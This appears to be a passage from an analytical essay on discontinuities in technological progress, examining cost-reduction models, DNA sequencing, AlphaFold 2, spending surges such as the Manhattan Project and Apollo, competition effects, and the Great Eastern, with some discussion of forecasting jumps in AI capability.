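With a single component whose possible costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a new draw beats the current cost c with probability c. When it does, it halves the cost on average. Successes become rarer as the cost falls, so the expected cost after t attempts is 1 ÷ (1 + t). When each component affects d components including itself, the cost eventually follows a power law:

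cost ∝ attempts^(−1 ÷ (γ × d))

Here γ measures how hard it is to improve one component. If γ × d is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost. If it is 3, doubling them cuts the cost by about 20%, which is typical of real industries. Designs whose components depend more on each other improve more slowly, because a change has to work for many components at once.

In real designs, some components are more entangled than others. The ones that improve most slowly become bottlenecks and eventually make up most of the total cost. McNerney and colleagues found that the number of these worst bottlenecks determines how much progress fluctuates. In one simulation with seven components, four tied for slowest to improve, and the total cost fell fairly evenly. In another, one component improved much more slowly than the rest, so the cost hardly changed for long periods, then dropped sharply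 when a rare attempt improved that component.

The reason is averaging. A successful change halves a component's cost on average, so it halves the total cost if there is only one component, but lowers it by just 0.5% if there are 100 independent components of equal cost. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, seems to follow a similar pattern. By early 2025, participants had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, an average speedup of about 14% each.

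In the model, competition only increases the number of attempts per year. With ten times as many attempts, the technology goes through the same drops in cost ten times as fast, so a drop that would have equalled 20 years of progress equals two. Competition therefore makes breaks smaller when measured in years but not in percentage terms, because the number of bottlenecks depends on the design, not on how many people are working on it.

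This might help explain why the superconducting temperature record jumped in 1987, while many laboratories were searching for better materials. The record belongs to a single material, so one discovery can move it a long way. The comparison is loose, though, because a temperature isn't a sum of component costs. The model also assumes blind trial and error and a fixed design, so it can't represent a new mechanism that replaces the design. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing the model with engineers' charts of which parts affect which, but they did not do so.

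### DNA sequencing

The cost of DNA sequencing fell abruptly from 2008, although it was a contested metric that many people had been trying to lower. In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute began funding projects to bring the cost of a human genome down to $100,000 and then to $1,000. In 2006 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million for sequencing 100 genomes quickly and cheaply. Several companies were also developing or selling new machines.

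The institute has published the costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The last column of the table shows how far the cost was ahead of the trend from 2001 to October 2007, when the cost fell by about 35% a year.

| Date | Cost per human genome | Years ahead of the 2001–07 trend |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | – |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million | – |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million | 2 |
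| October 2008 | $343,000 | 6 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 | 9 |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | 12 |
| May 2022 | about $500 | 8 |

This was a burst of faster progress over about four years rather than a single jump, and no quarter added as much as two years to the lead. Afterwards the cost fell by only about 22% a year, more slowly than before 2008. If the institute had published figures only for 2007 and 2011, the same progress would have counted as a 12-year break.

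The older machines separated DNA fragments in at most a few hundred fine tubes at a time, while the new ones read millions of fragments at once on a surface. The new machines read shorter fragments, so a laboratory had to cover the genome about 30 times instead of 6 to piece it together. The cost of reading a given length of DNA therefore fell even faster than the cost of a genome. It dropped about 100-fold in the year to October 2008, putting it almost exactly ten years ahead of trend.

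The dates partly reflect when the institute's centres changed their equipment. A company had sold the first of the new machines in 2005, more than two years before the steep fall in these figures. Still, a 21-fold fall in the cost of sequencing a genome in one year is hard to reconcile with the idea that a crowded field has only small improvements left. The many people working in this field were also looking for new methods, and several firms found workable ones at about the same time.

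### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is an AI system from DeepMind that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, calls it the biggest success of AI in science so far. Its breakthrough came in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Teams in the contest predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet made public. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids are close to their true positions.

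For the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed between about 30 and 40 from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins in the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods.

The size of this break depends mostly on the choice of baseline. A straight line from 2006 to 2018 puts AlphaFold 2 roughly 15 years ahead of trend, while a line through 2016 and 2018 puts it about one year ahead, because the first AlphaFold had already steepened the trend. If the baseline stops in 2016, the trend is nearly flat, and the two AlphaFolds together could be almost any number of years ahead. The proteins also change from one contest to the next, which makes the small changes before 2016 hard to interpret. A precise figure in years would therefore mean little,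 but scores clearly rose abruptly, gaining nearly 50 points in four years, in two steps, after a decade of little progress.

This metric looks heavily contested if we count groups, but less so if we count money. About a hundred groups took part in 2020. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, an essay by a researcher in the field, names eight leading scientists outside the AlphaFold team and says there were many more. But most of them ran university laboratories, and few could match DeepMind's computers or full-time engineers. Christiano could reasonably call the problem popular but poorly funded. Yudkowsky could reply that the AlphaFold 2 paper had only 34 authors, well within the size at which he thinks research teams can still work.

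Later progress fits Christiano's argument better. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* describes AlphaFold 2 as a side project at DeepMind, while its successors are the whole purpose of a sister company, Isomorphic Labs, which has raised $600 million and then a further $2 billion. The essay finds only marginal improvement despite this much larger investment, apart from real gains that Isomorphic has reported on some of the hardest cases. That is one researcher's judgement, and the newer systems also attempt harder problems, such as predicting how proteins bind to drugs. The slowdown could also have happened without competition, because a score already above 90 out of 100 has little room to rise.

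### Competition and effort

Nobody seems to have measured effort across many technologies and compared it with how often their trends broke. McNerney and colleagues note that effort is hard to measure directly, so researchers substitute total production, investment, installed capacity, research spending or time, and disagree about which is best. Bloom and colleagues counted researchers, but to explain growth rates rather than breaks.

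A study could combine research spending in each field with rankings of breakthrough patents. *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* (2016) looks for breakthroughs in the network of citations between patents. In one field with more than 30,000 patents, its best measure ranked three known breakthroughs near the top. But an influential patent doesn't necessarily cause a jump in any metric, and recent patents have had too little time to collect citations.

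For now, it is reasonable to expect fewer breaks equal to a century of past progress in contested metrics, mainly because these metrics usually improve quickly. There is much weaker evidence that competition itself prevents sudden large gains. Progress in fibre and chess suggests that a crowd finds and adopts improvements early, but both also have many parts, which could explain why their progress was smooth. DNA sequencing improved 21-fold in a year while competition was intense.

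A study that did measure effort should compare jumps both in years and as multiples of the old record. If competition only speeds up progress, jumps in contested metrics should be smaller in years but equally large as multiples. If competition also uses up the big improvements, as Christiano and Shah argue, the jumps should be smaller on both measures.

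## Low prior investment and sudden spending

There are two reasons to expect sharp breaks in fields that have received little money. First, a neglected field still has easy improvements left, so a modest project can make a lot of progress. Second, a sudden surge of money can fund decades' worth of work in a few years, even if each improvement is as hard as before.

Progress per dollar can help distinguish the two explanations. It should rise sharply if low prior investment left easy gains, but stay the same or fall if a surge in spending caused the break, since people in a hurry waste money. SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 for less than a tenth of what NASA thought its own methods would have cost, which fits the first explanation.

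### How a surge compresses progress

Suppose a field spends 1 unit a year for 50 years, then 150 units in 3 years. If progress is proportional to total effort, the surge brings 150 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate in 3 years, a discontinuity of 147 years.

Now suppose that returns diminish, so progress follows the square root of total effort. Total effort rises from 50 to 200 units, which takes progress from √50 ≈ 7.07 to √200 ≈ 14.14. Just before the surge, progress was rising by about 0.071 a year, so

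discontinuity = (14.14 − 7.07) ÷ 0.071 − 3 ≈ 97 years

AI Impacts normally divides instead by the average rate over the whole earlier period, which is 0.141 a year and gives only 47 years. The table also includes a case with even steeper diminishing returns, where the average starts from the end of the first year.

| Progress follows | Years ahead, at the latest rate | Years ahead, at the average rate |
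|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 147 | 147 |
| Square root of total effort | 97 | 47 |
| Logarithm of total effort | 66 | 14 |

The last row may be the most realistic for many technologies because, in McNerney and colleagues' model, the logarithm of cost falls linearly as the logarithm of effort rises.

In all three cases, spending jumped while the relation between effort and progress stayed the same. At the old budget, the field would have needed 150 years to do the same work.

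Low prior investment matters because the size of the break depends on the surge relative to earlier spending. If the field had already been spending 50 units a year, another 150 units over 3 years would have just continued that rate.

The size of a break also depends on when the results appear. If the field in the first example set a new record in each year of the surge, AI Impacts' formula would give three breaks of roughly 49, 25 and 16 years. The breaks shrink because each record makes the trend steeper for the next, and none of them is large. The project produces a single break of 147 years only if it has no results that count until the end, either because it is secret or because partial success is worthless.

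### What the Manhattan Project cost

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost up to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* gives $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Grace's 2015 figure of $19 billion, which she called "nominal", is ten times too high if nominal means the dollars of the time. Her 2020 figure of $23 billion in 2018 dollars is consistent with the Brookings figure.

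In its most expensive year, the project took about 0.4% of US GDP and 1% of federal spending. Its total cost was about two-thirds of what the United States spent on all bombs, mines and grenades between 1942 and 1945.

The effort model also requires a figure for earlier research on explosives, and nobody seems to have one. Grace writes only that the project was "presumably" a sharp increase. Earlier spending on fission is better documented. Gross and Sampat (2022), in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, describe how the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran American wartime research, built up the work before the army took over. In 1941 the fission programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. The agency's fission contracts came to about $19 million, around 1% of the project's final cost.

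Most of the rest went on factories. Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, took 63% of the money and Hanford, which made plutonium, took 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. The experimental reactor that produced the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, would have had to run for 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for one bomb. Hanford's reactors made that much in under a year.

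### Whether the money caused the jump

Spending alone cannot explain the whole jump. If the world had previously spent about $270,000 a year on better explosives, $1.9 billion would equal 7,000 years of effort, the same as the size of the break, but no amount of money would have produced a chemical explosive thousands of times as powerful as TNT. The energy came from nuclear physics, and the money determined how soon anyone could use it. A cheaper, slower project would probably have produced a similar jump some years later.

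Explosives improved slowly for centuries, then improved enormously after the United States spent heavily on them. Grace finds this coincidence puzzling because the spending doesn't explain the size of the improvement.

One possible link is that the physics attracted the money. If a government can't buy a slightly nuclear bomb for a small sum, it may be worth spending a large sum on a very powerful one. Grace compares this to toothpaste that comes only in large buckets. You might buy a bucket if you had no other choice, but it would be a bad deal if the shop also sold small tubes.

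The war may be another link, because it made all weapons more valuable, so any new weapon was more likely to be worth building as soon as it became feasible. But Grace notes that this weakens the toothpaste argument, since a country fighting for survival might buy the bucket even if tubes were available.

The government also paid extra to get the bomb sooner. In May 1942 it was backing five methods of producing bomb material, because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. It dropped centrifuges by the spring of 1943 and heavy-water reactors soon afterwards. According to Brookings, the three uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge took 53% of the project's budget. Other countries later built bombs for much less. Grace suggests that the bomb was potentially so cheap for its power that the United States could pay a huge premium to build it quickly and still get reasonable value.

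She tentatively concludes that all these reasons played a part, and that there was at least one real coincidence, which is that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history. This seems right, since the war explains much of the spending and the timing, and the physics explains the size of the jump.

### Explosive power per dollar

If the bomb had been an easy gain that nobody had pursued, it should have been much cheaper than the equivalent amount of TNT. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) estimates that an early bomb cost roughly $25 million to make, slightly more than the $21 million or so for equivalent TNT. It gives the bomb's yield as 200 kilotons, but this must be a slip for 20, since $21 million would have bought only about 24,000 tons of TNT at the price AI Impacts uses.

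Including development costs makes the bomb's explosive power more expensive. AI Impacts calculated $111,000 per ton, which is probably too low because it used Brookings' $20 billion as 2014 dollars, while Brookings gives that sum in 1996 dollars. AI Impacts also cites a total of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which works out to about $144,000 per ton. On either figure, explosive power per dollar fell rather than jumped.

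These results seem to support a general theory of smooth progress. If projects become slightly cheaper every year, people will start each one as soon as it is worth the money, so none will suddenly become a bargain. Large advances could still happen, but only at great expense. Grace rejects this as an explanation of the atomic bomb, because nobody had considered building one earlier and decided to wait until it was cheaper. A few years before, most physicists didn't think it was possible.

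The comparison also leaves out delivery. One aircraft could carry a nuclear bomb, while thousands of tons of TNT required a fleet, and aircraft and crews cost far more than the explosives. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano estimates that the wartime bombs cost about as much per death as firebombing, even including the cost of the whole project. By 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, he thinks they cost about a tenth as much. Readers objected that slow bombers might not have reached a well-defended target, so the true advantage is uncertain. On Christiano's figures, the weapons took about four years to make and four more to become much cheaper per death than conventional bombing, so the change was very fast but not a single jump.

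### Radar, the V-2 and the space race

Spending on radar surged in a similar way, but the technology made no obvious single leap. Scientists understood the basic principle before the war, but their equipment worked poorly at the very high frequencies where radar would be most useful. In 1940 a British mission brought the United States the cavity magnetron, which produces powerful microwaves. That November the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a radar laboratory with about 20 scientists. It grew to nearly 4,000 people and, according to Gross and Sampat, supported work on more than 100 radar systems. By 1945 the armed forces had bought over $3 billion worth of radar, more than the cost of the Manhattan Project.

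Sempere counts this as a big discontinuity because progress was fast, although each new set was only somewhat better than the last. Shah considers it normal because more effort brought more progress. Without a numerical series, we can't say whether any set was ten years ahead of trend. If there was a sharp jump, it may well have been in microwave power, but two physicists at the University of Birmingham had built the magnetron before the American money arrived.

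The V-2 rocket broke the altitude record in one leap in October 1942, when it reached about 85 kilometres, twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells. That was about 120 years ahead of a linear trend from the balloon flights of 1783, but only about ten years ahead of an exponential one. According to Sempere's notes, the German missile programme cost about as much as the Manhattan Project. The spending doesn't fully explain the leap, because the army's test rockets had been flying since 1934, when they reached only a few kilometres, and their progress couldn't affect the record until they flew higher than shells and balloons.

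The Apollo Moon programme is a better test of the effort model because its budget was public. The Congressional Research Service compares Apollo with the Manhattan Project and with federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis.

| Programme | Cost (2008 dollars) | Budget years | Highest share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | $22 billion | 5 | 0.4% |
| Apollo | $98 billion | 14 | 0.4% |
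| Energy technology research | $118 billion | 35 | 0.1% |

Apollo broke some records sharply. In 1966 the farthest anyone had travelled from Earth was about 1,370 kilometres, and in 1968 Apollo 8 took three people about 377,000 kilometres away. That was roughly 1,950 years ahead of a linear trend starting from the first human spaceflight in 1961, or 19 years ahead of an exponential one. But the distance to the Moon set the size of this jump, because there was no closer destination beyond Earth orbit that people much wanted to reach, while spending determined whether the astronauts got there in 1968 or decades later.

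A surge in spending can also disappoint. Energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, as much as Apollo's yearly average, but people generally regard it as less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that Apollo had one clear goal and one customer, the government. Energy researchers had to find technologies that were clean, secure and cheap enough for private firms to buy. The service didn't track any energy metric over time, so we can't rule out a sharp improvement in one, but the spending clearly produced nothing comparable to a Moon landing.

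Some of the ten large robust events involved spending on a single enormous object rather than on research. The Pyramid of Djoser was 4.8 times as tall as the previous record, and scaling up a pyramid that much without changing its shape takes about 110 times as much material. A ruler can pay for that without anyone learning much. For such metrics, total past effort matters less than the largest sum anyone has been willing to spend at once.

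### Printing

Printing is a better example of low prior investment than of a surge in spending. Shah presumed that scribes put little of their labour into finding better ways to copy, and compares copying to translation today, where far less is spent on machine translation research than on translation itself. But nobody seems to have counted how many people were trying to find faster ways to copy books.

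Gutenberg developed his press with loans from a local financier, without a programme comparable to the Manhattan Project. His most important advance was probably a way to cast large numbers of identical metal letters. Even if that had long been feasible, printing also needed cheap paper, which water-powered mills had been making in Europe only since the thirteenth century. The opportunity for a large gain may therefore have existed for only about two hundred years before him.

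The data don't show a clear break with the printing press. AI Impacts found that book production doubled every 104 years until shortly after the press was invented, and every 43 years from then on. The price of books fell sharply, but Grace notes that it had fallen about as much not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment. Printing was probably an easy gain, but producing millions of books took many new presses and printers.

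### Whether a jump caused by spending is technological

Shah and Kokotajlo discussed this question online after Sempere suggested that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Shah disagreed. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that language models improve predictably as they get larger, and had built a larger one to see if the pattern continued. It did, so Shah considered GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

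Another participant objected that the researchers' expectations were irrelevant, and that how far and how quickly GPT-3 had improved on the previous best result mattered instead. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest earlier model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months before.

Shah replied that when more spending improves results along a known curve, any jump comes from the spending, which "feels quite different from a technological discontinuity". He put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in that category. He didn't think GPT-3 was a jump even in spending.

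Kokotajlo pointed out that several of the discontinuities AI Impacts identified had come from jumps in investment. If those count in the historical record, AI forecasters shouldn't leave them out. He also complained that Cotra, in a well-known forecast, mostly assumed that AI spending wouldn't jump. As far as he remembered, she hadn't checked whether any major organisation might be secretly running something like a Manhattan Project.

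Shah answered that he had never denied that spending could cause jumps. He wanted to treat those jumps separately because we can estimate how likely a jump in spending is. He calculated that a secret five-year American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest AI projects at the time, which cost about $100 million. But their computing power had recently been growing about tenfold a year, so even that much spending would put a project slightly less than four years ahead of trend. Kokotajlo accepted the point and said he had misread Shah.

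Kokotajlo also objected that perplexity isn't the only thing that matters. A model could stay exactly on trend for predicting text and still jump in its ability to reason or write code. Shah agreed that this was possible, but neither thought GPT-3 had made a strategically important jump of this kind.

The disagreement about definitions seems less important than what each person wants to know. A historical count should include breaks produced by either money or insight, because the cause makes no difference to people facing a new weapon. The cause matters a lot to a forecaster, though, because the two kinds of break have different warning signs.

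### What budgets can reveal in advance

Sudden spending is easier to anticipate than a discovery because forecasters can observe a planned budget before the money has any effect. Nobody studying government spending in 1937 could have learned that fission was possible. But in 1961, anyone could read that the United States intended to land people on the Moon within the decade, and could follow the appropriations each year.

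To forecast progress from a budget, we also need to know what the money will buy. OpenAI had a measured relation between model size and performance, but energy planners in the 1970s had no equivalent, so their budgets were little help in predicting how much energy technology would improve. Even insiders can get the cost badly wrong. The Manhattan Project ended up costing 15 times its first estimate of about $148 million.

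Governments can also hide their spending. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. But secrecy itself can be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to warn Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

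In several of these cases, the discovery came before the heavy spending. Physicists discovered fission in 1938, large-scale funding began in 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. The magnetron also came before the American radar laboratory. A forecaster who missed the discovery might still have had a few years to notice the spending.

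## Small numbers of competitors

The same budget can pay for one large project or many small ones, and the choice affects the record. Suppose the size of the largest feasible ship grows by 5% a year. If 20 companies take turns building to that limit, launching one ship a year between them, the record rises by 5% a year. If a single company builds to the limit once every 20 years, each ship is about 2.7 times as large as the last.

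Neither pattern contains a discontinuity, because AI Impacts' formula subtracts the 20 years of waiting. But the lone company's record depends on what its owner wants. If he builds cautiously for decades, the record falls behind what is feasible, and it jumps when a more ambitious owner takes over. Among 20 companies, at least one will probably be building close to the limit already, so an ambitious newcomer can't raise the record by as much.

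When attempts are rare, the earlier trend is also hard to judge. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere puts a 1586 voyage around the world either 203 or 240 years ahead of the trend in travel time, depending on whether he uses the time or its logarithm. But only the first two explorers' voyages came before it, and he trusts his data mainly for 1870 to 1931 and the years up to 1961.

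### The best and the second best

If n competitors each make one independent attempt with the same chances of success, the winner's lead over the runner-up depends on n and on how common extreme results are.

If every result between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform distribution), the n results divide the range into n + 1 intervals of the same average length. The average gap between the best and the second best is therefore

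gap = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

With an exponential distribution, results get rarer by the same factor for each extra unit of performance. If the average result is 1, the best attempt beats the second best by 1 on average, however many people compete. The expected best still rises with n:

expected best = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

A Pareto distribution makes extreme results much more common. With an exponent of 2, a result twice as good is only four times as rare. The expected gap between the best and second-best results is the expected best divided by the exponent, so here it is half the expected best, regardless of the number of competitors.

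| Distribution | Best of 4 | Gap to second | Gap as share of best | Best of 99 | Gap to second | Gap as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 48% | 5.18 | 1.00 | 19% |
| Pareto, exponent 2, minimum 1 | 3.66 | 1.83 | 50% | 17.7 | 8.8 | 50% |

More competitors therefore mean smaller steps only if extreme results are rare enough. How rare they must be depends on the shape of the trend. If the trend rises in a straight line, the absolute gap matters, and it shrinks only if extreme results are rarer than in an exponential distribution. If the trend grows by a constant percentage, the proportional gap matters, and it shrinks even with an exponential distribution.

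The same calculation gives the expected size of steps in a record. If the attempts come one after another, the nth has a 1 in n chance of being the best so far. When it is, the previous record is the second best of the n attempts, so the expected step is the gap in the table. On average, 4 attempts set about two records and 99 set about five. The results are the same whether 99 companies try once each or one company tries 99 times, as long as the attempts are independent.

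Economists use this mathematics to study prices, because a firm can charge more if customers like its product much better than the next best. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) shows that for a bell curve, the gap between the best and second best shrinks very slowly, in proportion to 1 ÷ √(ln n), where n is the number of firms. Going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves it. For Pareto distributions, both the gap and the best result grow with the number of firms. According to *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025), the expected best of many draws from a Pareto tail with exponent α grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of draws. If α is 2, four times as many draws double the expected best.

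Failed and mediocre projects rarely leave recorded performance figures, so it is hard to know which distribution fits a real technology. A firm physical limit, such as the one on chemical explosives, makes a uniform distribution more plausible. Competitors also copy each other's designs and buy parts from the same suppliers, so a hundred firms may amount to only a few independent attempts.

### The Great Eastern

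The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. That range favoured an enormous ship, because the room for coal grows with the cube of a ship's length, while water resistance grows roughly with the square. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship.

The ship was a commercial failure. The Far East route never had enough traffic, so its owners moved it to the Atlantic, where it could not compete with faster ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) cites an account of the first American venture, which took in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. Interest on the company's debts came to $5,000 a day. When a rock tore an 83-foot gash in the outer hull, no dry dock in the United States was big enough to repair it. The owners sold the ship in 1864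 after years of losses.

Sempere offers the Great Eastern as proof that one person who ignores economic incentives can cause a sizeable discontinuity. Grace also found no better explanation for the ship than that Brunel thought it would be good. But Brunel also had a new material, iron. Wooden warships of about 335 feet were already straining at the seams, while the Great Eastern's iron hull was 692 feet long.

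HMS Warrior, which also had an iron hull, gives a rough idea of how much iron contributed to the Great Eastern's size. The Royal Navy built her two years after the Great Eastern, in response to a French armoured warship. By the old British measure of tonnage, she was about 1.5 times as large as the navy's previous largest ship, and AI Impacts puts her 77 years ahead of trend. The Great Eastern was nearly four times as large as the Warrior. Even with a serious rival and a new material, the navy made a moderate jump, so most of the rest of the Great Eastern's size seems to have been Brunel's choice.

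If warship sizes were following a hyperbola, Brunel's ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend, rather than about 400. When AI Impacts plotted 1 ÷ tonnage³ against time, the warships fell in nearly a straight line that reaches zero around 1869, when tonnage on this curve becomes infinite. A ship launched in 1858 could therefore be at most about 11 years ahead of the curve, however large it was.

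Later history counts against this reading, since the ship remained the longest ever built until 1899 and the largest by gross tonnage until 1901. That lead of about 40 years is much longer than the hyperbola implies, but much shorter than 400 years. Even 40 years could be an overestimate if the ship's losses discouraged people from trying again.

Sempere thinks that competition between liner companies prevented another discontinuity. This fits an old shipping periodical in the Maritime History of the Great Lakes archive, which describes the record for the longest ship as falling with "persistent regularity" for seventy years, except while the Great Eastern existed. However, neither source separates the effect of competition from that of needing to fill cabins and fit into harbours, which would also have restrained a monopoly.

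Grace lists Brunel's involvement among the things that seem to go with discontinuities, and also credits him with the Warrior. AI Impacts' study of ships instead connects the Warrior with John Scott Russell, who built the Great Eastern with Brunel. The other discontinuity linked to Brunel is the Atlantic cable of 1866, which was laid seven years after he died. His connection to it is that the Great Eastern laid the cable, so that ship is the only evidence for the pattern.

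### Cyrus Field and the missile builders

Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind the Atlantic cables, put in a lot of his own money, and when investors lost interest, he raised more and formed new companies. Grace, relying on Wikipedia's account, thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. But his persistence had little effect on the size of the jump, because an equally good cable arriving ten years later would still have been more than 2,000 years ahead of the slow trend in ships.

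Field also had potential rivals. In 1865 Western Union began building a telegraph line to Europe by way of Alaska and Siberia. It abandoned the line after Field's cable worked in 1866. Without him, the connection might have come a few years later by a different route.

Only the Soviet Union and the United States competed seriously to build an intercontinental missile. The American Atlas first flew in 1957, the same year as the Soviet R-7, and covered its full range in November 1958. Without the R-7, the speed record would have jumped by a similar amount about 15 months later, because a missile's range largely determines its speed.

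The best-versus-second-best calculation applies only when the old and new records come from the same kind of attempt, which they did not in this case. The two missiles performed similarly, but the previous record belonged to an aircraft, and either missile would have beaten it by a huge margin. More missile programmes would probably have brought the date forward without making the jump much smaller.

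### Rival technologies and the size of steps

Marketing researchers have studied whether competition is associated with smaller steps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) followed 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, the researchers recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They counted any improvement as a step and measured the number of years between steps.

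Their model estimates how the sizes of steps and the waits between them vary with the number of competing technologies. It also accounts for when each technology appeared, the order in which rivals entered, and the pattern of earlier steps. The coefficient for the number of competing technologies was −0.11 for step size and +0.42 for waiting time, both statistically significant. Because the model is exponential, one more unit on its scale of competition reduces the expected step size (measured in logarithms) by about 10% and lengthens the expected wait by about 52%.

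Christiano's argument about crowded fields suggests that competition makes progress smoother through many small, frequent improvements. Here, improvements were smaller when there were more rivals, which supports this idea, but they were also less frequent. Together, the two coefficients imply that progress was about 41% slower with more rivals.

An average step is worth as many years of progress as the average wait between steps, so longer waits make each step worth more years. AI Impacts' formula for measuring breaks in years subtracts the wait, which leaves the average step on trend. A sharp break requires a step that is unusually large for the time since the last one, and average step sizes don't show how often such steps occur.

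Sood and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of the number of competitors from that of spending, because they had no data on research budgets. They suggest that rivals divide a limited supply of money and researchers, leaving less for each technology. They counted technologies rather than firms, so liquid-crystal displays count as one competitor however many companies make them. Technologies in the same market tended to behave alike, so the 25 technologies are less informative than 25 independent cases would be.

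A technology can make a big leap even when its rival improves steadily. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps barely improved for almost 20 years, while arc-discharge lamps got better every few years and overtook them. Gas-discharge lamps then improved substantially and regained the lead.

Economists have studied concentration among firms more often, but usually with other measures of innovation. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and four colleagues counted patents held by British companies, weighting each by how often later patents cited it. They found the most innovation at intermediate levels of competition. Patent counts don't measure how far a performance record moved, so the study by Sood and colleagues is the closer test, despite its weaknesses.

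### Whether someone else would have done it

If a field has few competitors, removing one person could change its history. The economist Arthur Diamond (2026) argues in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* that this is often true. From the stories of inventors and entrepreneurs such as Wilbur Wright, Leo Szilard and Elon Musk, he concludes that progress is not always incremental or inevitable. He thinks people's urgency, courage and perseverance can matter.

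Diamond is criticising the theory of the adjacent possible, which Roger Koppl, Stuart Kauffman and colleagues applied to technology in a 2023 book. In their model, people make new goods by modifying or combining existing ones. A fixed share of the possible combinations is plausible, and each plausible one has a fixed chance of producing something valuable. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of goods, so a long period of stagnation ends in an explosion of new goods. The book compares the appearance of cars to frost pushing stones out of the soil.

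Diamond objects that the equation uses fixed numbers, when the chance that a combination works should depend on who is trying it, how long they persist, how much money they have, and whether the law lets them profit. This criticism is reasonable, but the equation counts kinds of goods and doesn't predict how far any one metric will jump, so refuting it would not show that individuals cause sharp breaks.

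Simultaneous invention is evidence against giving individuals too much credit. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Some involved technologies that changed abruptly. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both invented the modern process for producing aluminium in 1886, and Sempere counts aluminium among his 12 big breaks. In 1987 a group in Beijing found superconductivity above 90 kelvin in the same family of compounds as YBa2Cu3O7 within weeks of the American discovery.

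These examples don't show how common simultaneous invention is, because Ogburn and Thomas did not count the inventions that only one person made. Diamond's stories have the opposite bias, since he chose people who seem to have made a difference. Neither collection can give the probability that someone else would have produced a particular advance within, say, five years.

Who the competitors are can affect the date of a sharp break, its size, or both. Anyone who had discovered YBa2Cu3O7 would have measured about the same superconducting transition temperature, so different discoverers would have changed the date of the jump but hardly its size. Shipbuilders, however, choose how large a ship to build. Nobody else launched a ship comparable to Brunel's in the 1860s, and without him the size record would probably have risen in several smaller steps over the next 40 years.

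One person therefore probably has the most influence on the size of a break when existing methods allow something much better to be built and only a few people can afford to build it. Such a project can be easier to foresee than a discovery. Work on the Great Eastern began in 1854, so anyone who followed shipbuilding had nearly four years to learn that the record would jump.

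## Signs in the trend before a break

Anyone could watch the Great Eastern being built, but outsiders can't see that a laboratory is about to find a better superconductor. In such fields, a forecaster may have only the earlier records to go on. Those records might help predict when the next jump would come if trends became uneven before they broke, or tended to break again after breaking once.

### Uneven trends

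AI Impacts judged progress to be linear throughout or exponential throughout in 20 trends. In ten others, the researchers sometimes chose a line and sometimes an exponential. All ten of these had a discontinuity, and Grace reports that the 20 consistent trends were about half as likely to have one. Chance alone would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time. Another seven trends, most of which had too little data to show any shape, had no discontinuities.

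The result is partly circular, though. Suppose a metric rises in a straight line from 10 to 20 over 50 years, then jumps to 40. The whole series now looks more like an exponential, so a researcher may switch from a linear fit to an exponential one. In that case the break itself made the trend inconsistent, so nobody could have noticed the inconsistency beforehand.

An irregular trend is also easier to depart from. AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships when it compared the data with lines and exponentials, but none when it used a hyperbola. The tonnage had followed a fairly regular curve that neither a line nor an exponential could match, so new ships kept appearing to jump ahead of the trend.

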